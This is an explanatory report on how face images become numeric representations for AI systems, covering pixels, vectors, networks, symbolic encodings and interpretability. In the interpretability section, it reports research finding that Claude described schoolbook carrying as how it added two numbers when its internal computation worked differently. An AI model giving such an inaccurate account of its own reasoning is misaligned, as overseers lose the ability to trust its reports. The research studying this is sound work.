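# How images such as faces are encoded as data for AI systems, and how network outputs are made intelligible to people

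## What the representation problem is

In artificial intelligence, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else and that the system uses in its place. An encoding is the rule or process that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a representation. Computers work on numbers and other discrete symbols, while a face has a continuous surface and looks different in every light, so a person or a program has to determine how to describe it. The first part of the representation problem is that a computer can hold only a description of a face. The second is that people cannot read the description when it is made by a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following written rules).

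This report uses one example throughout. A camera photographs a woman. A face recognition system compares the photograph with a single stored one, such as her passport photograph, and reports whether both show the same person. Later, an operator searches for her in a gallery of a million stored photographs, and the system returns the most similar ones. In both tasks, the system compares descriptions of faces, not the faces themselves, so anything the descriptions leave out has no effect on the result. The operator receives a number and has to decide what to do with it.

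### A description in place of a face

The problem of describing the world to a machine predates today's networks. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) called a representation a surrogate, a stand-in inside the reasoner for a thing that exists outside it. They asked what a surrogate stands for and how close it is to the original. No surrogate for a physical object such as a face can be completely accurate, because only the object itself is. Every surrogate for it omits something and may also introduce features that the object never had. Mathematical objects such as the pair (3, 4) are the exception, because a computer can represent them exactly.

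Davis and colleagues had hand-built notations such as logic and rules in mind, but their argument depends only on the difference between a thing and its stand-in, so it also applies to photographs. A photograph of the woman loses the depth of her face and may add glare from the lamp. They concluded that a system that reasons widely enough from imperfect stand-ins will reach some false conclusions, even if its reasoning is sound. If two women differ only in something the encoding omits, no comparison of their encodings can tell them apart. The realistic goal is an encoding whose omissions do little harm to the task.

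They also distinguished a representation from a data structure. The pair (62, 34) is just two numbers until a rule ties them to something, such as the distance between the woman's pupils and the width of her nose in millimetres. When people design a system, they write that rule down. The numbers in a trained network also correspond to something about the face, but no document records what it is.

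### Vectors and similarity

Nearly every system discussed below encodes its descriptions as vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers that can represent a point or a direction in a space. For example, (3, 4) is the point three steps along and four steps up from the origin, or the arrow from the origin to that point. A vector with 500 numbers works the same way in a 500-dimensional space, although nobody can picture it.

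Two vectors can be alike in two ways. The distance between them comes from subtracting them entry by entry, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the differences are −1 and 1, and the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Cosine similarity measures direction alone. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of the first × length of the second)

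For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing 24 by the product of the lengths, 25, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they lie 5 units apart. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) meet at a right angle and have a cosine similarity of 0.

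The choice of measure matters, but it cannot make up for a poor encoding. Suppose, with invented figures, that an encoding records only the brightness of a woman's forehead, left cheek and right cheek, and gives (200, 160, 180) in daylight. In a dim room the same face gives (100, 80, 90), while another woman in daylight gives (190, 170, 180). The distance from the first woman's daylight picture is 14 to the stranger's picture and 157 to her own picture in the dim room. Cosine similarity handles this case correctly because uniform dimming shortens a vector without changing its direction, so the two pictures of the same woman score 1. But if an overhead lamp keeps her forehead bright and leaves her cheeks at half strength, the encoding gives (200, 80, 90). Her similarity to her own daylight picture then falls to 0.94, while the stranger's stays above 0.99.

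*Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) makes the same point with dogs. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like breed, may have very different pixels if the pose and setting differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may have very similar ones. A useful representation must respond to the small differences that separate the classes and ignore large differences that do not. For faces, it must keep what distinguishes this woman from others and discard the effects of lighting, pose and camera.

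### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is trained to produce such a representation in stages, called layers, each of which turns one vector into another. According to the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a layer computes each output number by multiplying every input number by a weight, adding up the products and a constant, and applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would achieve nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step.

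The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. Each photograph produces its own activations, while the weights are the same for every photograph once training ends. The woman's picture enters the network as a vector of pixel values, each layer computes an activation, and the last layer's activation is the output.

Suppose the last layer has three outputs, one for each person the system can identify, and the woman's photograph produces the raw values 2, 1 and 0. These values rank the three candidates, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each value and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

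The shares depend only on the gaps between the raw values, so outputs of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same shares. The textbook section *Softmax Regression* shows this for the general case. As a result, a photograph of a fourth person who is not in the training data still gets three shares that add up to 1. A share of 0.67 also does not guarantee that such answers are right two times in three. Only testing on fresh examples can show how often they are right.

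Training sets the network's weights by reducing the loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's answers are. For a softmax output, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the share given to the correct answer. If the woman is the first of the three people, the loss is −ln 0.67, about 0.41. If she is the third, it is about 2.41, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss. A training program works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. When the first person is the right answer, a step raises the first output and lowers the other two in proportion to their shares, 0.24 and 0.09. The program repeats this over many small batches of examples, and engineers then test the network on examples that weren't used in training.

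The loss depends only on the network's final answer. An activation in the middle of the network can take any form that helps to lower the loss, and nothing in training favours a form that people could read.

### Readable encodings and learned ones

*Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example small enough to show what follows from this. The task has three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 0 or 1. The correct output is *y* when *x* is 1 and *z* when *x* is 0. A network with one middle layer of two numbers can manage it. A person can choose the weights by hand so that the first middle number is 1 exactly when *x* and *y* are both 1, and the second is 1 exactly when *x* is 0 and *z* is 1. Training can also find weights, and in the textbook's run it did so after 10,000 passes through the eight possible cases. Both networks come within about 1% of the right answer. Four of the cases, worked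 out from the two sets of weights, look like this:

| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Correct output | Hand-set: middle activation | Hand-set: output | Learned: middle activation | Learned: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.993 | (5.21, 3.79) | 0.999 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.007 | (2.47, 0.01) | 0.003 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.993 | (0, 0) | 0.993 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.007 | (2.74, 0.17) | 0.002 |

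Anyone who knows the design can read the hand-set activations at a glance. The learned activations do the same job, but (5.21, 3.79) has no obvious interpretation, and the activation (0, 0) leads to opposite answers in the two networks. Another training run can produce quite different weights. According to the textbook, easily explained weights do not arise in practice, and this network has only eleven adjustable numbers. The textbook's next example, a network that sorts small pictures of handwritten digits, has about 407,000 and gets 97% of new digits right. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a typical system in 2015 had hundreds of millions.

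The main reason not to design every encoding by hand is that people are poor at guessing what a task needs. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) described how much of the work of applied machine learning went into choosing features, the measurable properties of an input that a program should look at. This work is slow, and its results are limited by what the engineer thought of. If she records the distance between the eyes but not the shape of the ears, every later stage lacks that information about the ears. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) says that designed representations can be as interpretable and reusable as one likes, but learned ones beat them on practically every task with enough data. It attributes the weaknesses of learned representations to current tasks and techniques rather than to anything inherent, so encodings that are both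 accurate and legible may be possible. The older dispute between symbolic and learned representations is partly about this tradeoff between interpretability and performance.

A learned encoding can also leave out what matters. Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) describes an example from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, then a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee from camera images. It drove well until it came to a bridge, where it swerved and he had to grab the wheel. After long testing with different images, Pomerleau found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to steer, and the bridge had none. The loss had rewarded good steering, and on the training roads the grass was enough for that. A face network could similarly come to rely on a background or hairstyle that happens to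 go with identity in its training photographs, and its scores on similar photographs would not reveal the problem.

People do not know how they recognise faces either. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher whom Castelvecchi interviewed, similarly argues that scientists trust their own brains without knowing how they work. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a full explanation of every weight, but it is less help to Pomerleau, who needed to know, before reaching the bridge, what his network was following.

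### What "intelligible" can mean

Making a network's output intelligible can mean three different things, and a system may do one of them well and another badly.

- **Stating the answer** turns the output into a form that a person can use, such as "same person, similarity 0.83" or a ranked list from the gallery.
- **Justifying the answer** gives reasons for it, for instance that covering the woman's eyes lowers the score more than covering her mouth.
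- **Describing the internal state** says what an activation holds, for instance that the vector at some middle layer carries the angle of her head.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it, but does not treat the division as absolute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes post-hoc methods as aiming to show how a model behaved and why, without revealing how it works internally. Most justifications of a face match are post-hoc. A description of an activation reveals more about the model's internals but does not establish a mechanism, because the vector may encode head angle without any later layer using it.

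Simple addition shows how much the three can differ. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the company's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude correctly answered 95 and, when asked how it got there, described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths of computation, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Claude's justification described a valid way to add, but it was a false account of how the model had reached its answer. The evidence for the parallel paths comes from Anthropic's own tools, which the company says capture only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what they show may be an artefact of the tools.

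Each kind of statement therefore needs its own check. Testing the answer "same person" requires knowing who is in the two photographs. Testing a claim that the eyes decided the match requires changing the eyes and seeing whether the score changes. Descriptions of activations are the hardest to test, because nobody has the correct description to compare them with. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that writes such descriptions in ordinary sentences, and reports that they sometimes include details that weren't in the text the model was reading. A reader can catch those by checking the text, but an invented detail about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

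## Choosing a form of representation: symbols, measurements or learned vectors

Before writing a program that compares faces, a designer has to choose what kind of description it will work on. The photograph of the woman can become a set of logical statements, a row of measurements, or a vector that a trained network computes. The choice limits what the program can work out later and affects how easily a person can spot a mistake.

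### One face in three forms

Let *p* stand for the woman in the photograph. In logical notation, part of her description might read:

left_of(eye1, nose); left_of(nose, eye2); not has_beard(*p*); has_scar(*p*)

Each name before a bracket is a predicate, meaning a property or relation that is either true or false of the things inside the brackets. As measurements, the same face might be recorded as 62 mm between the pupils, 34 mm across the nose and 50 mm across the mouth. As a learned vector, it might begin (0.12, −0.40, 0.07) and continue for several hundred more entries. The values are illustrative, but the differences between the three forms are general.

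| | Logical statements | Measured distances | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it records | The designer, by choosing the predicates | The designer, by choosing what to measure | The training process, within limits that engineers set through the examples, the loss and the vector's length |
| What a program can infer from it | Whatever follows by rule: here, that eye1 is to the left of eye2 | Differences, ratios, and whether two faces agree within measuring error | How similar two faces are overall |
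| What it cannot express | Degrees, and any likeness that has no predicate | Anything without a column, such as the scar | A statement such as "no beard" that a person can read or a rule can use directly |
| How a person finds an error | By reading the statement against the photograph, or by finding a contradiction | By measuring again | By testing the system on pairs of photographs whose identities are known |

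A program can catch some errors in the statements without seeing the photograph. If the description contains both left_of(eye1, eye2) and left_of(eye2, eye1), one of them must be wrong. Davis and colleagues give the example of a family tree, in which no chain of parent links may lead back to its starting point. Graphs in general can contain such loops, so the restriction comes from what the links stand for. Knowing what a description means therefore makes it possible to check it for errors of this kind.

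Measurements allow a weaker check. If a clerk types 26 instead of 62, anyone who knows the usual size of a face will notice. But nobody knows the usual range of the second entry in a learned vector, or what effect a wrong sign would have.

Borderline cases are hard to describe with statements. A man with three days of stubble either satisfies has_beard or does not, so somebody has to decide how much stubble counts as a beard. A missing statement is also ambiguous. If a description doesn't mention a scar, the person who wrote it may have looked for one and found none, or may never have looked.

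Davis and colleagues compare a representation to a strong pair of glasses that brings part of the world into focus and blurs the rest. They call choices about what terms to think in ontological commitments, and they show how these build up in layers. For example, the early medical diagnosis program MYCIN used rules that connect symptoms to diseases, while another, INTERNIST, matched a patient against descriptions of typical diseases. INTERNIST's designers then had to decide how to group the diseases, which they did mainly by organ, and after that which conditions to count as diseases at all. The designer of a face description similarly chooses statements over measurements, then picks the predicates, then decides what counts as a beard. With a learned vector, people still make commitments when they collect the training photographs and decide which ones show the same person.

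### The case for symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, made the strongest claim for the logical form. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, arranged into larger expressions, and that has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can also interpret an expression by carrying out a process that the expression designates. Any symbol may designate anything, so a programmer could replace has_beard with x17 throughout without changing how the program runs.

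Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligent action. Sufficient means that people can organise any large enough symbol system to behave with the breadth of human intelligence, and necessary means that anything that behaves with such breadth will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim that could prove false, of the same type as the doctrine that all living things are made of cells.

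They supported the sufficiency claim by pointing to twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled resources, interpreted scenes and played chess. The chess programs had gone from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then written symbol-manipulating programs that reproduced the behaviour. The other argument for necessity was that no rival theory was specific enough to show how it would produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

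The programs were good evidence that symbols can support reasoning in well-defined domains, but extending that conclusion to general intelligence was an extrapolation. The hypothesis could once be defended by its lack of rivals, but large trained networks are now a specific rival. They remain a rival even though they run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems, because the symbols the computer manipulates stand for weights and activations, and none of them need stand for a beard or an eye. A defender of the hypothesis could still hope to find symbols in the network's own activations, and only research on those activations can settle whether they are there.

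Newell and Simon's history of their own work hints at a difficulty that critics later raised. In 1956 they and their colleagues began to program with lists whose entries were the addresses of other lists. People who saw this kept asking which list finally held the data, but no list did, because the symbols only designated other symbols.

### What ties a symbol to a face

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned that puzzle into an objection to purely symbolic programs. He imagines someone who knows no language and must learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown characters, so the learner never learns what any of them means. A purely symbolic program is in the same position because it handles symbols by their shape alone. Anyone who reads has_beard(*p*) knows what a beard is, but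 the program does not. Harnad asks how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

The usual reply was that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad thought this left nearly all of the problem unsolved, because a camera supplies patterns of light and dark, and the system still has to identify features such as beards in them. He proposed building symbols in stages, starting from sensory input.

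1. **Icons.** The system keeps an analogue copy of what reaches its sensors. By laying one copy over another and registering the mismatch, it can judge how alike two inputs are. Harnad calls this ability discrimination, and it needs no names.
2. **Categories.** To identify something is to give the same name to many different inputs. Icons are no help here, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The system needs a filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things people might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the filter from icons paired with feedback about their names.
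3. **Symbols.** The names of these categories become the elementary symbols, which the system can combine. If it can already identify horses and stripes, the description "horse with stripes" lets it recognise its first zebra. The new symbol inherits its grounding from the two old ones.

Overlaying the woman's photograph on the stored one belongs to the first stage, but deciding that both show her belongs to the second because it requires features that persist when the lighting or pose changes.

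Harnad thought the names alone were not yet a language. A network that outputs "horse" whenever a horse appears has an inert set of labels until it can combine them into statements with a systematic meaning. He therefore wanted a hybrid that used networks to connect names to things and symbolic combination to build descriptions. He saw grounding as a problem for theories of the mind, and thought an engineer whose ungrounded program performs well has no reason to demand more of it. But he suspected that ungrounded programs would keep failing in strange ways. For example, a program might discuss a scene sensibly but fail to infer that a telephone is still there after the caller hangs up and leaves.

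Harnad wrote that the learner would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature than with the dictionary. Language models trained largely on text now converse fluently in Chinese, so written language evidently contains far more usable structure than the dictionary example suggests. This removes much of the support he drew from the failures of ungrounded programs, but it does not refute him, because his claim was about meaning and he had allowed that a program might perform well without it.

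A network trained on captioned photographs comes closer to Harnad's proposal. The captions serve as the feedback about names, and the network learns to connect the word "beard" with what pictures of beards have in common. For visible things, that supplies much of the link between word and object that he found missing. A sceptic can answer that the link is to photographs people chose to take and words they chose to write, and that pictures do little to ground a word like "citizen". Harnad's standard was behavioural, requiring a grounded system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, across the range that people manage. By that standard grounding can be partial, so a system may have it for "beard" but not for "passport holder".

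In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", as Jordanous (2020) recounts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed to do without explicit representations and build robots from layers of reactive behaviour that operate independently of each other. He thought that most intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, and he criticised researchers for defining neat formal descriptions of the world and assuming that the senses would supply them. The same criticism applies to the predicate has_beard if its designer writes the rules first and leaves the detection of beards for later.

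Brooks's point holds for many tasks. An automatic door can open for the woman without storing anything about her. But a passport check compares her with a photograph taken years ago, and the system can't sense her face as it was then, so it needs something to represent it. In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks also treats mobile robots as the foundation of AI research. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for the field, and that operating systems and databases are also real environments, in which experiments cost less.

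### Spreading a description over many numbers

Harnad left the learning of categories to networks, whose advocates had their own account of representation. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) begin with the simplest scheme, which they call a local representation. It uses one unit of the network, meaning a single entry in an activation, for each thing. They grant that this scheme is easy to understand and build. The gallery of a million people would need a million units, and a person could read the answer by finding the active unit.

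In a distributed representation, each person corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many people. Twenty units that are either on or off can form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns, enough for the whole gallery. The patterns can also overlap, which matters more than needing fewer units. Suppose the woman's pattern is (1, 1, 0, 1), her sister's is (1, 1, 0, 0) and a stranger's is (0, 0, 1, 0). The sisters have a cosine similarity of 0.82, while the woman and the stranger have a similarity of 0. In a local code, any two different people have a similarity of 0, even if they are sisters.

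Overlap lets a network generalise. Suppose one training step adds 1 to a later unit's weight for every entry that is active for the woman. The unit's weighted sum rises by 3 for her and by 2 for her sister, even though the step used no photograph of the sister. It doesn't change for the stranger. This is useful if the unit is being trained to detect something the sisters share, such as the shape of a jaw. But if it is being trained to identify the woman by name, the overlap makes the system more likely to mistake one sister for the other.

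McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton observed in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* that people are slower and less precise than computers, yet in the 1980s were far better at seeing objects in natural scenes, understanding language and learning from experience. They took this contrast as a reason to study computation by many simple units working at once. Hinton (1986) extended the idea from objects to concepts in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, treating them too as patterns of activity.

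The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the numbers in these networks correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. (Connectionism is the theory that minds work like such networks.) On this view, a person reading the vector may find no single entry that means "beard". The network's response to a beard may instead combine many small contributions from texture, edge and shade, each of which also contributes to its response to hair, fur or shadow.

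### The systematicity argument

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn sharply attacked this programme in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They objected that a network's representations lack parts that the network can recombine. They did not object to fine-grained features, which symbolic theories of speech sounds and vision had long used.

Their main evidence is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think related ones. English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, because each phrase is a separate item. If sentences are built from parts, the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" covers both. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts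 must be built from parts too.

They made a similar point about inference. A logical program infers "A" from "A and B" because of the form of the expression, so the inference works for any A and B. A network makes the same inference because the two occurred together in its training, so it may learn to infer "bearded" from "bearded and wearing glasses" without learning the corresponding inference for scars and hats.

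Adding vectors can lose the structure of a scene. If the vector for the woman is (1, 2) and the vector for a man beside her is (3, 1), a network that describes the scene by adding them gets (4, 3) whether the woman stands on the left or on the right. One remedy is to give each position its own entries. With the person on the left written first, the two scenes become (1, 2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 2), and a later layer can tell them apart. In 1990, Smolensky worked out a general version that multiplies each thing's vector by a vector for its role and adds the products.

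In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) mainly replied that connectionists had repeatedly tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen models proposed as answers to the challenge, including Smolensky's, but finds it generally unclear whether they succeed. The doubt arises from a dilemma that McLaughlin sets out in *Systematicity redux*. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of thought, but one that explains it by having parts and rules that act on them has only implemented the symbolic theory.

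The premise that people reason equally well across related inferences is also open to question. Given "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained", people readily conclude that the road is wet. Given the same rule and "the road is not wet", they are less reliable at concluding that it did not rain, although the same small set of logical rules covers both inferences. A theory that guarantees equal reliability on both fits human reasoning badly in such cases.

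Present-day language models handle both sentences about John and the girl without difficulty, so networks can behave systematically over a wide range of ordinary language. They may do so because training produced internal parts that combine by something like rules, or because the training examples were numerous enough to cover most of the combinations people try. Fodor and Pylyshyn would accept as an explanation only an architecture that makes systematicity unavoidable.

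How much structure a representation needs depends on the task. Comparing two faces takes a single similarity score and hardly any structure, so a learned vector suits it. Finding "the man to the left of the woman with the scar" depends on who has which property and who stands where, so a list of statements works better.

### Networks that name and programs that reason

Neuro-symbolic systems are meant to keep both advantages. In a common design, a network turns an image into names, and a conventional program applies written rules to them. Harnad's hybrid was an early sketch of the idea, but this design makes the symbolic part a separate module, which he did not want.

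Suppose a passport office accepts a photograph if the eyes are open and the person wears neither glasses nor a hat. A network assigns the woman's picture a probability of 0.95 for "eyes open", 0.40 for "glasses" and 0.02 for "hat". She is wearing thin-rimmed glasses. If the system converts each probability to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, the program receives "eyes open, no glasses, no hat" and accepts the photograph. The rule is right and the program applies it correctly, but the conclusion is wrong because "no glasses" is false.

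The system can preserve some of the doubt by passing on the probabilities. Treating the three as independent, the probability that the photograph is acceptable is

0.95 × (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.56

and the office can send anything so uncertain to a clerk. This works only when the network's doubts show in its output. Had it given "glasses" a probability of 0.01, the result would have been 0.92, and nothing in the rule could have recovered the truth. Harnad's zebra is exposed to the same fault. If the detector for stripes responds to the shadow of a fence, a horse in that shadow becomes a zebra.

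In return, the design lets a person locate errors. The program can print the statements it used, and a clerk who reads "no glasses" beside a picture of a woman in glasses knows which part failed. The rules are also easy to change. *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) criticised connectionism for not dealing with a lack of elaboration tolerance, a system's ability to take in a new fact or exception without being rebuilt. If the office decides to allow head coverings worn for religious reasons, a programmer can add a condition to the rule, although the network may need training to recognise a new category.

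Small naming errors add up when a program relies on many names at once. Suppose a network describes each face by twenty yes-or-no properties, gets each one right 95% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The descriptions of two photographs of the woman agree on a given property with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. They agree on all twenty with probability 0.905²⁰, or about 0.14, so a search for an exact match would miss her about six times out of seven.

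The programmer can allow up to two disagreements, which raises the chance of finding her to about 0.71. But about 200 of a million strangers would then pass as well, even if every property divided the gallery evenly and independently of the others, which real properties do not. The program is now counting disagreements between two rows of ones and zeros, which is a distance between vectors. The entries still have names, but the search uses similarity instead of exact logic.

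Engineers can also train the network through the rule, because the formula for the passport check is ordinary arithmetic. With the values above, raising the probability of "glasses" by 0.01 lowers the result by about 0.009, so a training program can work out which way to adjust the weights from the verdict alone. Nobody then has to label every photograph for glasses and hats. But the rule treats glasses and hats alike. If the output called "glasses" responds to hats and the output called "hat" responds to glasses, the verdicts and the loss stay the same. A woman in a hat would then be correctly rejected but told, falsely, that she was wearing glasses. To rule this out, someone has to check the names of the outputs against photographs that people have labelled for glasses and hats.

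## From a face to pixels, and from pixels to a few measured features

Statements, measurements and learned vectors all start from a photograph already stored as numbers. The first such photograph, made in 1957, shows a face. According to NIST's *First Digital Image* (2022), Russell Kirsch and his colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) built a scanner for their computer, SEAC, and the first picture they scanned was of Kirsch's three-month-old son, Walden. The photograph turned on a drum while a sensor measured the light reflected from one small square at a time.

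Kirsch (1998), in *SEAC and the Start of Image Processing*, reports that the scan had 176 rows of 176 squares. Each square was 0.25 mm wide, and the computer stored it as one binary digit, black or white. The picture therefore took 30,976 digits, about two thirds of SEAC's memory.

Today, a system that compares photographs of the woman works on the same kind of grid. Its input is typically a colour picture of her face, 112 pixels wide and 112 high, with three numbers for each pixel, or 37,632 in all. Several steps turn her face into those numbers, and each discards some information that is then unavailable to later steps.

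### Sampling and rounding

Sampling means measuring light at a limited number of places. Each square of the grid is a pixel, and its number reflects the average light that falls on it. The woman's pupils are 62 mm apart, so if they are 125 pixels apart in the original photograph, each pixel covers about half a millimetre of skin. An eyelash a tenth of a millimetre thick makes a pixel slightly darker, but the photograph doesn't record its shape. Fine regular patterns can also produce false detail. If the stripes on her collar are slightly narrower than the pixels, the two line up in some places and not in others, and the photograph shows broad bands that the collar doesn't have.

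The square grid was convenient, but half a century after the scan Kirsch apologised for the square pixel, as Science News' *Circling the square* reports. He compares the grid with a sixth-century mosaic in Ravenna, whose makers used about 80 by 46 pieces and chose the shape and colour of each one to suit that part of the picture. A version with 100 by 58 square pixels looks much worse, although it has more pieces.

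The next step after sampling is quantisation, rounding each brightness to one of a fixed set of levels. Kirsch's group began with two levels, partly because researchers liked to describe nerve cells as either on or off. He later called this a serious mistake. To get greys, the group scanned the picture twice, with a different cut-off between black and white each time, and laid one scan over the other. A square that was black in both scans stayed black, and a square that changed between them became grey. Two cut-offs give three levels, and 255 cut-offs would give the 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, that most digital photographs use now.

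With 256 levels, rounding does little harm in the middle of the range, but the picture loses detail at both ends. If three spots on the woman's forehead are so bright that their values would be 260, 290 and 310, the camera records 255 for all three, and darkening the picture afterwards makes them the same grey. In deep shadow, three spots may get the values 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying these by 20 gives 60, 80 and 100, which brightens the shadow but doesn't fill in the levels between them.

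The program in Kanade's *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces* (1973) had only 32 brightness levels. When it first scanned one photograph, the shades around the nose ran only from 8 to 26. The program then scanned that region again with a different beam intensity, which spread the middle shades over all 32 levels and recorded anything darker or brighter as 0 or 31. This was possible because the paper photograph was still in the scanner, whereas a program that receives only a digital file cannot rescan the photograph to recover missing shades.

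### Colour and compression

A colour photograph has three channels, which record the red, green and blue light at each pixel. The three values at each pixel summarise a continuous range of wavelengths, so two materials that reflect different mixtures, such as skin and well-matched makeup, can produce the same values. Most cameras measure only one of the three colours at each point on the sensor, through a filter, and estimate the other two from neighbouring points, so two thirds of the colour values in such a photograph are estimates.

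The camera then compresses the picture. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, first converts the three channels into one for brightness and two for colour. It usually keeps the brightness of every pixel but only one pair of colour values for every four pixels, which halves the data. Next it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from an even grey to fine ripples. It then divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 20, a weight of 47 is stored as 2 and decoded as 40, while a weight of 7 is stored as 0, so that pattern disappears from the block.

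Fine ripples usually get the largest steps because people notice their absence least. This suits human viewers, but it may remove skin texture that would have helped to tell two similar faces apart. SEAC had the equivalent of about 6,000 bytes of storage, but Kirsch's group did no work on compression because, he explains, storage was so expensive that nobody thought of keeping many pictures.

### Finding, aligning and cropping the face

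A face detector searches the photograph for regions that look like a face. A landmark program then estimates the positions of a few points, typically the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment rotates, resizes and shifts the picture to bring these points as close as possible to standard positions, and the system cuts out a square around them.

Suppose the woman's head is tilted, so that one eye is 120 pixels to the right of the other and 35 pixels higher. The distance between them is √(120² + 35²) = 125 pixels, and the line between them slopes by about 16 degrees. If the standard positions put the eyes level and 35 pixels apart, the program rotates the picture by 16 degrees and shrinks it to 35 ÷ 125 = 0.28 of its size. The 112-pixel crop covers 112 ÷ 0.28 = 400 pixels of the original in each direction. Each new pixel combines about 13 original ones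 and spans 1.8 mm of her face.

This step discards the tilt of her head, the size of her face in the picture, and her neck, shoulders and surroundings. Discarding most of this is useful, because none of it identifies her, and a network that never receives the background cannot learn to rely on it the way Pomerleau's network relied on the grass. But the crop also loses fine detail, and a scar 1 mm wide now takes up about half a pixel.

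If she stands far from the camera, her eyes may be only 14 pixels apart. The program then enlarges a patch about 45 pixels wide to the same 112 pixels. The patch has about 2,000 pixels and 6,000 colour values, but the crop still has 37,632 numbers. The program calculates the extra numbers from neighbouring pixels, so they add no information about her.

### Damage and how to detect it

Alignment cannot fully correct for a turned head. If the woman turns 30 degrees to one side, the 62 mm between her eyes appears as 62 × cos 30°, or about 54 mm. A program that aligns by the eyes alone enlarges the picture to compensate and makes her face about 15% too tall. Using the mouth as well gives a better compromise, but rotating and resizing a flat picture cannot turn her head back, and the far side of her nose may not appear in the picture at all.

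Errors in the landmarks cause similar damage even if the photograph is good. Suppose the program places one eye on the eyebrow, 30 pixels too high. The measured line between the eyes is now about 136 pixels long and slopes at 28 degrees, so the program rotates the picture 12 degrees too far and makes the face 8% too small. Every feature then lies in the wrong place, and a network trained on well-aligned faces receives input that was rare in its training data.

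Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, place a quality check before the step that extracts features. Simple measures can detect many of the faults above:

| Fault | What it does to the crop | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad exposure | Makes bright or dark areas uniform | Count the pixels at or near 0 and 255 |
| Low resolution | Replaces measured detail with estimates | Count the pixels between the eyes before resizing |
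| Blur | Spreads edges over several pixels | Measure how abruptly brightness changes |
| Turned head | Hides or narrows one side of the face | Compare the distances from the nose to each eye |
| Wrong landmarks | Moves, tilts or resizes every feature | Measure how far the aligned points lie from their standard positions |

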